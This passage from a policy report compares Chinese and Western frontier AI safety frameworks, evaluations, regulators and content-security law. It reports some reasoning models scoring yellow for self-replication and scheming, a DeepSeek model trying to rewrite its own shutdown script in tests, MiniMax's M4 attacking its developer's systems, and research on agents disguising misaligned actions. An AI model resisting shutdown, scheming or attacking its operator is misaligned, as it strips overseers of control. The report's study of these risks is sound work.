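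Much of the method came from abroad. An earlier Shanghai AI Lab paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), presented the yellow line as a way to "complement and extend" policies such as Anthropic's. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports the first evaluations under the framework, cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR. Its account of how AI might assist a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of a pathogen, draws on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American developers. The lab also used Inspect, free software from the British AI Security Institute, to run its biological troubleshooting tests.

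The laboratory tested 18 models, eight from DeepSeek and Alibaba and ten from Western developers. None crossed a red line.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
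| Biological and chemical weapons | Possibly yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone |

The biology results were the most worrying. In one benchmark, BioLP-Bench, models must find an error planted in a laboratory protocol that would make the experiment fail. Human experts find 38.4% of these errors. OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found 44.6%, and DeepSeek's R1 found 20.9%. But R1 had the best model score on a different troubleshooting test, 76.9% compared with 79.0% for experts.

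These scores are only a proxy for how much a model would help someone build a weapon, and the laboratory acknowledges that experiments with human participants would measure this more directly. It was also cautious about cyberattacks. It could not rule out that frontier models had crossed the yellow line, even though most models could solve only hacking challenges that the fastest human team had solved in under 11 minutes.

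The results are also well out of date. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) produced an updated report for the laboratory in February, and in August Concordia AI announced that the indices on its own risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The laboratory tested other organisations' models, so its report can't show whether DeepSeek or Alibaba runs such tests. The laboratory also develops its own models, the Intern series, but none was among the 18 it tested.

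### Who has adopted the framework?

A Tsinghua University web page lists the evaluation report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and says "international AI safety institutions" have adopted it, without naming any.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) is the best evidence that a developer has taken up the Shanghai framework. Five people from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai wrote it as a companion for open-weight models. It uses the red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework but changes much of what follows from them.

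The changes were necessary because version 2.0's safeguards for the yellow zone assume that the developer controls access to the model. They include checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring where people deploy it. None of this works once anyone can download the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after further training, and treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed model.

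They add a fourth consideration, a society's ability to withstand harm. A model crosses the threshold when its capabilities, its likely users and the settings in which they can use it create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and too dangerous in one that doesn't. This makes sense, but it gives a developer more room to argue that a particular release is safe.

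Beckert expected professional ideas to produce differences when a foreign model fits badly with local institutions. Here it fit badly with a business model, since many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The Chinese experts kept the thresholds and rewrote the safeguards, whereas people with no professional attachment to the idea could have dropped it.

Helping to write guidance is still a weaker step than adopting a policy. The companion's recommendations are for open-weight developers in general, and it explicitly leaves some of the tension between openness and safety unresolved.

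Z.ai's behaviour is more informative. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A professional norm might produce this kind of delay. The companion can't have caused it, because Concordia AI's newsletter covered the staged release on 10 September, two months before the companion appeared. But Z.ai's staff may have known the Shanghai framework by then.

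State pressure is another possible cause. The same issue of the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology. Whatever Z.ai's reasons were, its release gave other Chinese companies a precedent. MiniMax's plan for M4 three months later, with the weights to follow once safety evaluations are complete, looks more like the release of GLM-5.3 than Anthropic's release of Mythos. DeepSeek's new policy covers some of the same risks as the framework, but that alone doesn't show that DeepSeek used it.

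### Statements, reports and research agendas

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of AI experts mostly from China and Western countries, come closest to stating duties. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, published by the American think tank IAPS, reports that the first three meetings produced joint statements expressing strong concern about AI's risks. It also reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute that develops models, was closely involved.

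In 2024, scientists at the Beijing meeting proposed a red line against AI that improves itself or other AI unless people have explicitly approved the work and helped with it. This goes beyond shared knowledge because it is a rule about what nobody should build. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A company could let its models do most of its research, have a manager sign a form each week and claim to have complied.

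Later that year, a statement from the dialogues urged governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Zhang and colleagues name three of its Chinese signatories: Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University, and Zhang Hongjiang, a senior figure at the Beijing Academy. Three months later, TC260 published its draft guidelines for AI emergencies. The statement may have had little effect on the guidelines, but these signatories were better placed to influence officials than DeepSeek's engineers were.

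The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) set out priorities for safety research, such as better ways to test for dangerous capabilities and to monitor a system after release. Xue Lan sat on its planning committee with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. The new edition, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), adds a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. Because the Consensus is a research agenda, a developer can agree with all of it without changing how it releases models.

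The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, gives governments a review of the evidence on AI's risks. More than 30 countries and international bodies, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel, who gave technical feedback. The report notes that developers' frameworks share many elements, including threat modelling, red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities. But the frameworks differ on how often to test, how much safety margin to leave below a threshold and what to do after a model crosses one. Some mention deleting the model's weights, while others mention only a pause. We would expect this pattern if developers shared methods but had no professional rule on how strictly to apply them.

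Chinese developers' staff were more involved in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the work with Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The experts and contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance, as frontier safety frameworks do.

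However, the list of contributors includes people who only commented, and the report does not represent their employers' views. No one on the list is from DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the report did not bring together safety staff from leading Chinese and American developers, though they may meet elsewhere.

The same few people also meet repeatedly. Zeng Yi, Bengio and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai in 2024. Zhou, Bengio and Xue Lan attended its 2026 forum. Zhang Ya-Qin, the one industry guest among those named in 2024, was a former president of Baidu. People who meet this often can develop strong shared expectations, but most of them don't decide when a company releases a model.

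### China's counterparts to the safety institutes

Safety institutes are a fairly clear case of isomorphism. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) describe all three as technical government bodies that test advanced models and have no regulatory powers. They suggest that the institute may be the first model of AI governance that different governments adopted in a similar form.

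China did not set up an AI safety institute at first. The Chinese AI Safety Network had a website in English but not in Chinese, and Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether it had influenced any of the projects it listed. The network seems to have existed mainly to give foreigners a counterpart to talk to. IAPS instead identified five established bodies that were doing work similar to a safety institute's.

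| Body | Relevant work |
|---|---|
| CAICT | Tests models on its Fangsheng platform; helps lead the industry alliance behind the Chinese safety commitments |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Built the OpenCompass testing platform and SALAD-Bench, which covers weapons and manipulation |
| TC260 | Writes standards and the government's AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | Runs an annual forum for Chinese and foreign experts |
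| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Hosts safety sessions with foreign speakers; works on the international dialogues |

CAICT is an example of how ideas from abroad can enter a domestic test. Its report on the Fangsheng testing platform prominently cited Geoffrey Hinton's worry that AI might take over, and one of the platform's benchmarks apparently checks whether a model appeals for rights. The platform also tests for violations of "public order and morality".

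China eventually announced an official counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes most of these five institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes it to an internationally connected group of Chinese policy entrepreneurs who wanted a body that could discuss frontier risks abroad and still fit domestic politics. Carnegie also says the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one ranked below economic growth.

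In July 2025, within months of being founded by experts with foreign contacts, the association convened the session at which Chinese companies updated their safety commitments. The companies promised to look harder at misuse in frontier fields, which is close to those experts' concerns. This is the strongest link between the professional networks and what Chinese companies have promised, but it is not purely professional, because a state-backed industry alliance ran the commitments.

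Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where power lies mostly with officials who know little about testing models rather than with those who know the most. China still has no evaluator with clear authority over frontier risks. CAISI, the American testing centre, depends on voluntary agreements with developers and can't block a release. Experts in both countries therefore have to persuade companies, which makes the strength of professional norms more important.

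### Where researchers train and work

Formal education should make developers most alike when they hire from the same universities, which Chinese and American developers do less than one might think. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

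A researcher trained in Beijing may have studied the same textbooks as one trained at Stanford, so where researchers trained is weak evidence of differences in technical knowledge. It matters more for norms, which people usually pick up from teachers and colleagues. If most of DeepSeek's researchers have only ever had Chinese employers, any sense of duty they have about safety probably came from those workplaces. But DeepSeek is one company, and the study covered its researchers in general rather than those who work on safety.

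Joint research can also spread norms, but here too the evidence suggests that Chinese and Western researchers work separately. Min and colleagues found that purely Chinese teams wrote most of China's AI papers up to 2019. Some recent safety work looks similar. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of frontier risks, lists only institutions in China, and Liu and colleagues all give the Shanghai AI Laboratory as their affiliation. Exceptions include *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), whose authors come from Oxford, MIT, Concordia AI and a dozen other organisations. A few papers aren't enough to establish how common such collaboration is, and a count of joint papers in safety research would be a better test.

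Chinese researchers can take up a topic without foreign co-authors. Concordia AI collected Chinese papers on frontier safety from April 2023 to May 2024 and found growing attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse. Earlier evaluations had concentrated on toxicity, bias and content security.

Western and Chinese developers can't share some safety knowledge. Since April 2024, the American nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting. According to Asia Society, the agency and Anthropic have also developed classifiers to detect dangerous nuclear requests and are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. This helps make the forum's members more alike, but Chinese researchers can learn only what the participants choose to publish.

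### Can a field without licences bind its members?

A sceptic could object that AI safety is not a profession in the sense the theory requires. A surgeon who ignores the accepted standard can lose her licence, and then no hospital will employ her. AI safety researchers have no licence, no common code of conduct, and no professional body that can expel them. If a developer's safety team refuses to approve a model, the company can overrule the team or hire a different one.

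But in DiMaggio and Powell's account, hiring and promotion can have much the same effect as licences, as with the Wisconsin school superintendents. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can often choose where to work, so a company with a reputation for recklessness may struggle to recruit. Amodei's account of job candidates who chose Anthropic for its safety practices suggests that this happens in the United States, although he is not a neutral source.

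Career ties can also count against people. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, the new head of CAISI, four days into the job because of his previous work as a researcher at Anthropic. Staff moves between companies and government are one of the main ways professional standards spread, and in this case a political decision blocked one.

There is less evidence of pressure through reputation and hiring in China. In *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, researchers criticised DeepSeek for documenting no safety tests before it released V3.2. This resembles the way a profession reproaches its members, but there is no sign that DeepSeek lost customers or staff as a result. Companies also published safety results for very few of the 857 Chinese models counted, although benchmarks for dangerous capabilities were free to download for at least part of the period covered.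 Most companies evidently did not feel obliged to report whatever tests they ran in private.

ByteDance's new safety department, which Concordia AI's newsletter covered in October 2026, could matter more over time. Like the personnel departments Meyer and Rowan described, it gives trained specialists a place in the organization, and specialists have their own reasons to defend the methods they know. But a company can also use a department to look responsible. The evidence for a binding norm would be stronger if the department's staff delayed a profitable release, or if a Chinese researcher turned down a job because of the employer's safety record.

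## Why could content-security duties make practice differ when the research is shared?

Chinese regulators set numerical targets for what an AI service may tell the public, but none for whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control. Two companies that read the same papers may therefore use the same methods for different purposes and spend different amounts on each risk. There is good evidence that Chinese developers train and filter their models for different content from Western developers. It is much less certain that this work takes staff and money away from tests for catastrophic risks, partly because developers keep their safety budgets private.

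### What the law requires

The main duties come from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven government bodies, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. For a company that wants to open a chatbot in China, they work roughly like this:

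1. The company checks whether it is serving the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without doing so. Selling access through a programming interface counts as a service.
2. It has to keep prohibited content out of the service. Article 4 begins with "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes extremism, ethnic hatred or obscenity, or spreads harmful falsehoods. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property and privacy, and asks for accurate answers.
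3. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. As Zhang and colleagues read it, the company must do both before release.
4. If the company later finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. It also has to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

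Article 9 treats the company as the producer of its model's output and makes it responsible for that content. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. For a company that has just paid to train a new model, a suspension or a late launch could easily cost more than a fine.

### What the standard measures

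Article 4 does not specify how a company should show that a model upholds socialist values. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers this in detail (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The standard, which took effect in November 2025, is recommended and not binding in itself. But its introduction presents it as support for filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that wants a smooth filing has good reason to use it as a checklist.

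The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, such as harming the national image, and nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, grossly inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

To test for these risks, a company builds banks of questions and samples from them. The standard's reference methods give these figures:

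| What the company tests | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
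| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the largest bank for people to judge and at least 1,000 for software to judge, and the model has to reach 90% both times. They draw at least 300 from each of the two smaller banks. The company should update all three banks at least monthly and keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update weekly.

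The bank of questions that a model should answer covers subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes. A company therefore can't pass by training its model to refuse everything political. The model has to give acceptable answers to most of the questions in the bank.

However, the 90% mark is an average, so a model can meet it while doing badly on particular risks. The first 17 risks need at least 50 questions each. If a bank of 2,000 questions had the minimum for each of these risks, a model could fail every question about four of them and still score 90%. The overall score wouldn't show this pattern, though the test of refusals would catch some of these failures, and a regulator who noticed the pattern would probably object.

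The standard's list of 31 risks doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. But according to Zhang and colleagues, a February 2024 forerunner of the standard included an instruction for companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. A tester could still count a nerve gas recipe as terrorism or other illegal content, but the standard doesn't require test questions on such topics.

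### Are published weights covered?

The Interim Measures regulate services and do not mention published weights, so uploading a model for others to download doesn't seem to require a filing. Legal scholars and industry experts writing in *Science* also read the rules as exempting open-sourcing. Anyone who uses the weights to run a public service in mainland China becomes a provider and takes on the content-security duties. DeepSeek publishes weights and also runs a chatbot, so it has to comply for the chatbot.

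The standard does cover some models that run on a user's device. The provider has to activate the service through official channels, check the output against keyword lists, keep safety logs and send updates when the device is online. These rules suit an assistant that a phone maker installs and maintains, but they would do little to constrain someone running a copy of the weights on a private server abroad.

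### Five routes to different practice

Content-security duties could make Chinese and Western practice differ in at least five ways. These are inferences from the rules and from the theory of isomorphism, and some are better supported than others.

| Route | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Chinese developers grow alike among themselves but unlike foreign ones | Good for content, weak for other safety practice |
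| A measurable legal duty draws staff and money from unmeasured risks | Indirect and mixed |
| Developers give the same training method a different target | Good |
| Filters on a service do not travel with downloaded weights | Good |
| Official sensitivity discourages companies from publishing results | Expert opinion and one reported case |

### One rule for Chinese developers

A national rule should make developers' practice similar within a country but not across borders. Chinese developers that want to serve the public at home all have to meet the same content duties. Many of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and 01.AI, helped draft the standard for the Standardization Administration of China.

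A Western company that doesn't serve the mainland public has no reason to build these question banks. If it offered a service there that broke the rules, Article 20 would let the internet regulator have the service blocked.

The similarity may be fairly shallow even within China, because each company writes its own questions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete intensely and replace their models quickly. Some of the similarity could therefore be decoupling, in which companies keep similar compliance files but do different work. The standard also gives developers no common method for risks it leaves out, which may be one reason Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data while MiniMax restricted access to its model.

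### Competition for staff and money

A company can measure its progress towards a 90% pass mark and knows the consequences of failing, but it has no comparable measure of the chance that its model helps cause an epidemic. Managers dividing a limited budget may favour the work with a deadline and a score, even if they think the epidemic risk is worse.

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a developer has 100 units of staff time and computing power for testing. It spends x1 on content and x2 on catastrophic risks, and chooses the split that maximises

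w1 ln(a x1) + w2 ln(a x2), where x1 + x2 = 100.

The weights w1 and w2 measure how much the developer cares about each kind of test. The letter a measures how much each unit of the budget achieves, which depends on research that everyone can read. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The best split makes the last unit equally valuable on both sides, so w1/x1 = w2/x2. Content tests then get the fraction w1/(w1 + w2) of the budget.

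If the developer gives content and catastrophic risks equal weight, it spends 50 units on each. If a legal penalty then raises the weight on content to four and leaves the other at one, the developer spends 80 units on content and 20 on catastrophic risks, even though it cares about catastrophes as much as before.

Shared research doesn't change this split. If a new method doubles a, every unit achieves twice as much, but ln(2a x) = ln 2 + ln(a x), so the total rises by a constant and the best split stays at 80 and 20. The 20 units spent on catastrophic-risk testing now achieve what 40 did before. But a foreign developer with equal weights can read the same research, and its 50 units now achieve what 100 did, so the first developer still does only two-fifths as much of this testing as the second.

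This result depends on the formula, which always rewards doing better on content, whereas the actual standard has a pass mark. Suppose passing takes 80 units with the old methods. If the new method doubles what each unit achieves, passing takes only 40, and a company that gains nothing from a higher score can move the other 40 to catastrophic risks. Shared research would then change the split a great deal. The real effect probably lies between these two results, because the question banks change every month and a company will want a margin above the pass mark.

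The safety budget may also grow. A company that must hire a compliance team might pay for it from profits or its marketing budget, without cutting its other safety work. In the example, a budget of 250 units split in the same proportions would restore catastrophic testing to 50. The two kinds of work also need somewhat different people. Much of the content work goes to annotators and the staff who monitor a service, few of whom could design a test for self-replication. The two are more likely to compete for computing power, senior engineers' attention and the last weeks before a launch.

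There is little evidence from companies, but their lawyers would notice a rise in enforcement. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), labelling rules for AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules drove such a rise in 2026.

ByteDance's new safety department can support either side. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report that ByteDance's research unit, Seed, would be the first frontier laboratory in China with such a department. If so, Chinese laboratories worked under the Interim Measures for more than three years before any set one up, as we would expect if they put content security first. But ByteDance set one up while those duties were still in force. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed was looking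 for ten researchers, which suggests a modest start.

Content-security duties evidently haven't stopped Chinese researchers from studying other risks, which counts against any strong version of the argument. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. However, the research groups are concentrated in universities, which don't have to file a chatbot with the regulator, so the papers can't show how companies divide their budgets.

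A broader theory has the same gap. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) argues that more regulation can leave an organisation with less control over its AI, because authority spreads across a growing number of committees and compliance units and nobody can act quickly. The paper offers no data. One of its four mechanisms, dependence on outside suppliers' AI, fits a bank better than a company that builds its own models. But a developer could still end up with a large compliance department that has no say over what its researchers test.

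### The same training method, a different target

Developers in both countries teach a model to refuse some requests by fine-tuning it, which is further training on examples of good answers. The method works the same way whether the examples concern nerve gas or separatism. A paper on how to make refusals more reliable is therefore equally useful to a developer in San Francisco and one in Hangzhou, even if their models refuse different things.

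The Chinese standard connects its list of risks to this method. It makes the safety of a model's answers one of the main measures of quality during training. It suggests either using the bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, or fine-tuning the model on examples that people have labelled for safety. The labelling rules should cover all 31 risks, and a second person must approve every safety label.

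China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safety differ fundamentally. The standard supports this view, but much more for political content than for the rest. Most of its 31 risks, including privacy, defamation, pornography and discrimination, would be familiar to anyone who has worked on content policy at an American company. But the minimum number of questions for each risk shows which ones matter most in China. The standard requires at least 50 questions each on harming the national image and inciting separatism, but only 20 on invading someone's privacy.

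The standard may also explain why two of the three Chinese models that Alex Colville asked about Uyghur culture praised the government instead of naming an exchange programme. A company that had to limit both prohibited answers and refusals would want its model to respond roughly this way. Three models' answers to one question can't establish the cause, and American developers also train their models to handle sensitive subjects carefully. But the praise would be hard to explain without considering what the developers had trained for.

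### Filters and downloaded weights

A company can make its chatbot safer by training the model itself or by adding filters that check what users type and what the model writes. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the effects of the training but not the filters.

DeepSeek now acknowledges this in its own policy. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risk. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company assesses the risks of its online services and its published weights separately. Every model it plans to publish, even one already approved for the chatbot, must go through tests in four risk areas without the filters that protect its online service.

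In a test that Concordia AI had reported about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The filters prevented most of these attempts, though 12% is still a bad result for a model that people are supposed to be able to switch off. Anyone who downloaded the weights would lose the filters' protection.

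The policy then sorts models by how they compare with rival models, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). If a model is weaker in a risk area than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety checks. If the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best restricted ones, DeepSeek must also analyse how close the model comes to a red line and reduce its risks. If the model matches the best restricted models, DeepSeek can publish it only after finding a sufficient safety margin and recording the reasons internally. In the last two cases, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve releasing the weights.

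ChinaTechNews also reports that the policy refers to red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, which is clearer evidence that DeepSeek drew on the shared research than the overlap in risks alone. But the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek's chatbot has to meet a 90% pass mark on content, while the company's experts decide how much margin is enough for a model that might help with a biological attack. They may have no better option, since there is no agreed limit for that risk.

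Content training is a partial exception to this route. The standard applies its 90% mark to a model's original output, before any other processing, so a company can't pass by putting a strict filter around a model that hasn't had content training. Some effects of that training should therefore remain in any weights the company publishes, at least until someone removes them with further training.

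Meta and Mistral have also published weights, so the problem isn't unique to China. But it affects Chinese developers more, because many of them publish their best models. A Chinese company can meet its regulator's requirements for the service and then publish the same model's weights without needing the regulator's approval. DeepSeek's separate approval for weights therefore goes beyond what the Interim Measures require, and Western developers that don't publish weights don't need it.

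### Pressure not to publish

In 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks. DeepSeek published no results. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* summarises the report and describes the tests as concerning public safety and social stability, with unknown timing and scope. Zhang and colleagues, citing the same newspaper, describe tests of self-replication and hacking. Both descriptions could be correct, but outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek ran a serious programme or a few quick tests.

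The experts whom Chang and Hsiao cite believe that Chinese companies keep quiet because the authorities are wary of AI's dangers. Sarah Sun, director of the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, contrasts them with OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk assessments partly to help raise money. A Chinese company whose model is seen as risky may have trouble with regulators and investors. If she is right, the same alarming result could help an American company's reputation and hurt a Chinese one's.

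The Interim Measures give companies some reason to be careful about publishing test results. A company that finds illegal content has to correct it and report it to the authorities, so publishing a high failure rate would reveal problems it has to correct. Officials and others who take part in assessments must keep commercial secrets confidential. The Measures require companies to tell the public what a service is for and who should use it, but not how it scored in tests.

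A simpler explanation may be that Chinese companies stay silent because no law requires them to disclose. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and China has no equivalent law. Ordinary commercial caution would have the same effect, and Western companies also leave out many results.

Recent events also count against a strong version of this route. After MiniMax disclosed M4's attack on its systems, a state-run newspaper praised the restraint of Chinese companies. DeepSeek's new policy lists loss of control as a risk, and its future releases must come with a public statement of the risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. Companies may have found these subjects safer to discuss once they appeared in official guidance. But DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins, so outsiders won't see all the evidence behind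 its judgment that a model is safe enough.

If the report about DeepSeek's private tests is accurate, the company was paying attention to risks outside the content rules well before it published a policy. That weakens the argument about staff and money and supports the one about secrecy. It also means that some of the apparent difference between Chinese and Western testing is a difference in what developers disclose.

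### Can content work help with other risks?

Some of the work done for content security can also support testing for catastrophic risks, so the two are not only rivals. A company preparing for a filing needs people who can write test questions, judge answers and repeat the tests after a model changes. It also needs someone with the authority to delay a launch until the model passes. Once these people are in place, adding another test is easier than creating a testing process from nothing.

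Suppose, in the invented example, that a quarter of all content work also counts towards catastrophic testing. The developer that spends 80 units on content and 20 on catastrophic risks then gets the equivalent of 40 units of catastrophic testing instead of 20, with no change in the split. An equal-weights developer also gains, from 50 to 62.5, but the first developer now does 64% as much catastrophic testing as the second instead of 40%.

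Managers who know about the overlap may decide that the content team already covers catastrophic risks and cut the specialists. With the weights in the example, the developer's best choice would be to move all 100 units to content, which leaves an effective total of 25, still better than 20 but far below 40. Overlap therefore helps most when someone protects the specialist budget.

How much content-security work overlaps with other safety work depends on the task. The standard requires companies to monitor inputs for attacks, check models for hidden backdoors, repeat their safety assessment after important updates, and set limits for suspending users who keep entering prohibited material. These measures could help against someone who wants to use a chatbot for hacking. Keyword lists would help much less against a trained biologist who asks a series of harmless-looking questions, and testing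 a model with a bank of questions can't show what an agent would do with a week of access to a company's servers.

Concordia AI's monitoring results fit this distinction. According to the title of its May 2026 report, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Work on refusals should help with misuse first, because misuse usually starts with a request that a model could refuse. But the title doesn't separate Chinese models from foreign ones, and developers everywhere work on refusals, so the pattern can't be attributed to Chinese law.

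Zhang and colleagues want regulators to build on the existing duties. Companies already have to document their training data, labelling rules and monitoring plans before they open a service, and regulators could add a frontier safety framework to those documents. Companies also have to test for the 31 risks, and regulators could add catastrophic-risk tests such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's. Zhang and colleagues see the standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that Chinese regulators would be willing to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities too.

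This seems a practical way to start, because it would use existing staff and procedures. But if regulators only added biological weapons as a 32nd risk, with 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, those questions would make up 1% of the total, and a model could fail all of them and still pass easily. Catastrophic risks would need a separate test with its own pass mark, and that test would probably have to be longer than a set of questions.

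Filing also covers only public services in mainland China. A company could publish a model's weights, or let the model do research inside the company, without triggering a regulatory check. Regulators would have to extend the filing duty beyond services to cover some of the risks that worry Zhang and colleagues most.

### Are official priorities widening?

The industry ministry's new safety benchmark is a useful test because it shows what officials want to measure. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that in July 2026 a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build it. The centre considered current frameworks inadequate for complex safety problems. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

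The benchmark will test for 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard. The same research centre helped draft the standard, so the benchmark probably uses the standard's list, though Chen doesn't say so. If it does, officials have a more thorough way to measure the old priorities. Stress tests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, will make the results harder to game. The same techniques would also help test for dangerous capabilities, but the announced plan doesn't explicitly mention weapons or loss of control.

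New binding rules show a similar pattern. In April 2026, China's internet regulator and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions and similar services. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the final version was softer than the draft overall but strengthened protections for children. The same issue describes a wave of Chinese research on agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguise misaligned actions as legitimate.

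The Chinese government's guidance now covers loss of control and weapons, so official concern is clearly wider than it was in 2023. The binding rules and the tests that officials count have changed much less. A Chinese developer that allocates its budget by legal risk would therefore still spend first on content security.

### Does Western law skew attention too?

Western law also makes some risks more expensive for a developer than others. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is 1,500 times SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. A manager who compared only these two figures would give copyright compliance priority over biological safety.

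Liability works best when someone can identify a victim and trace the harm. It gives developers a strong reason to prevent defamation, privacy breaches and injuries to particular users. It gives them less reason to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen, or that would bankrupt the company before it had paid for the damage. Chinese courts face the same problem, although Yablonskaya reports that they apply a harsher standard to AI in physical form, such as robots, than to software.

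The newer Western laws concentrate on severe risks rather than content security. But regulators can check whether a framework exists much more easily than they can judge whether its thresholds are sensible. A Western developer might therefore put too much effort into documents, or into the risks that the law names, just as a Chinese developer might put too much into its question banks.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades fit the idea that both systems skew developers' attention. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher on current harms than on safety frameworks, while Meta and xAI scored higher on safety frameworks. Anthropic received the same grade for both, which suggests that a company with enough money and interest can attend to both.

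Mistral received an F both for its safety framework and for current harms, although it has no Chinese content duties to distract it. A shortage of staff and money, or a lack of interest, can also leave a developer without a safety framework. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud may have been slow to publish frameworks for the same reasons.

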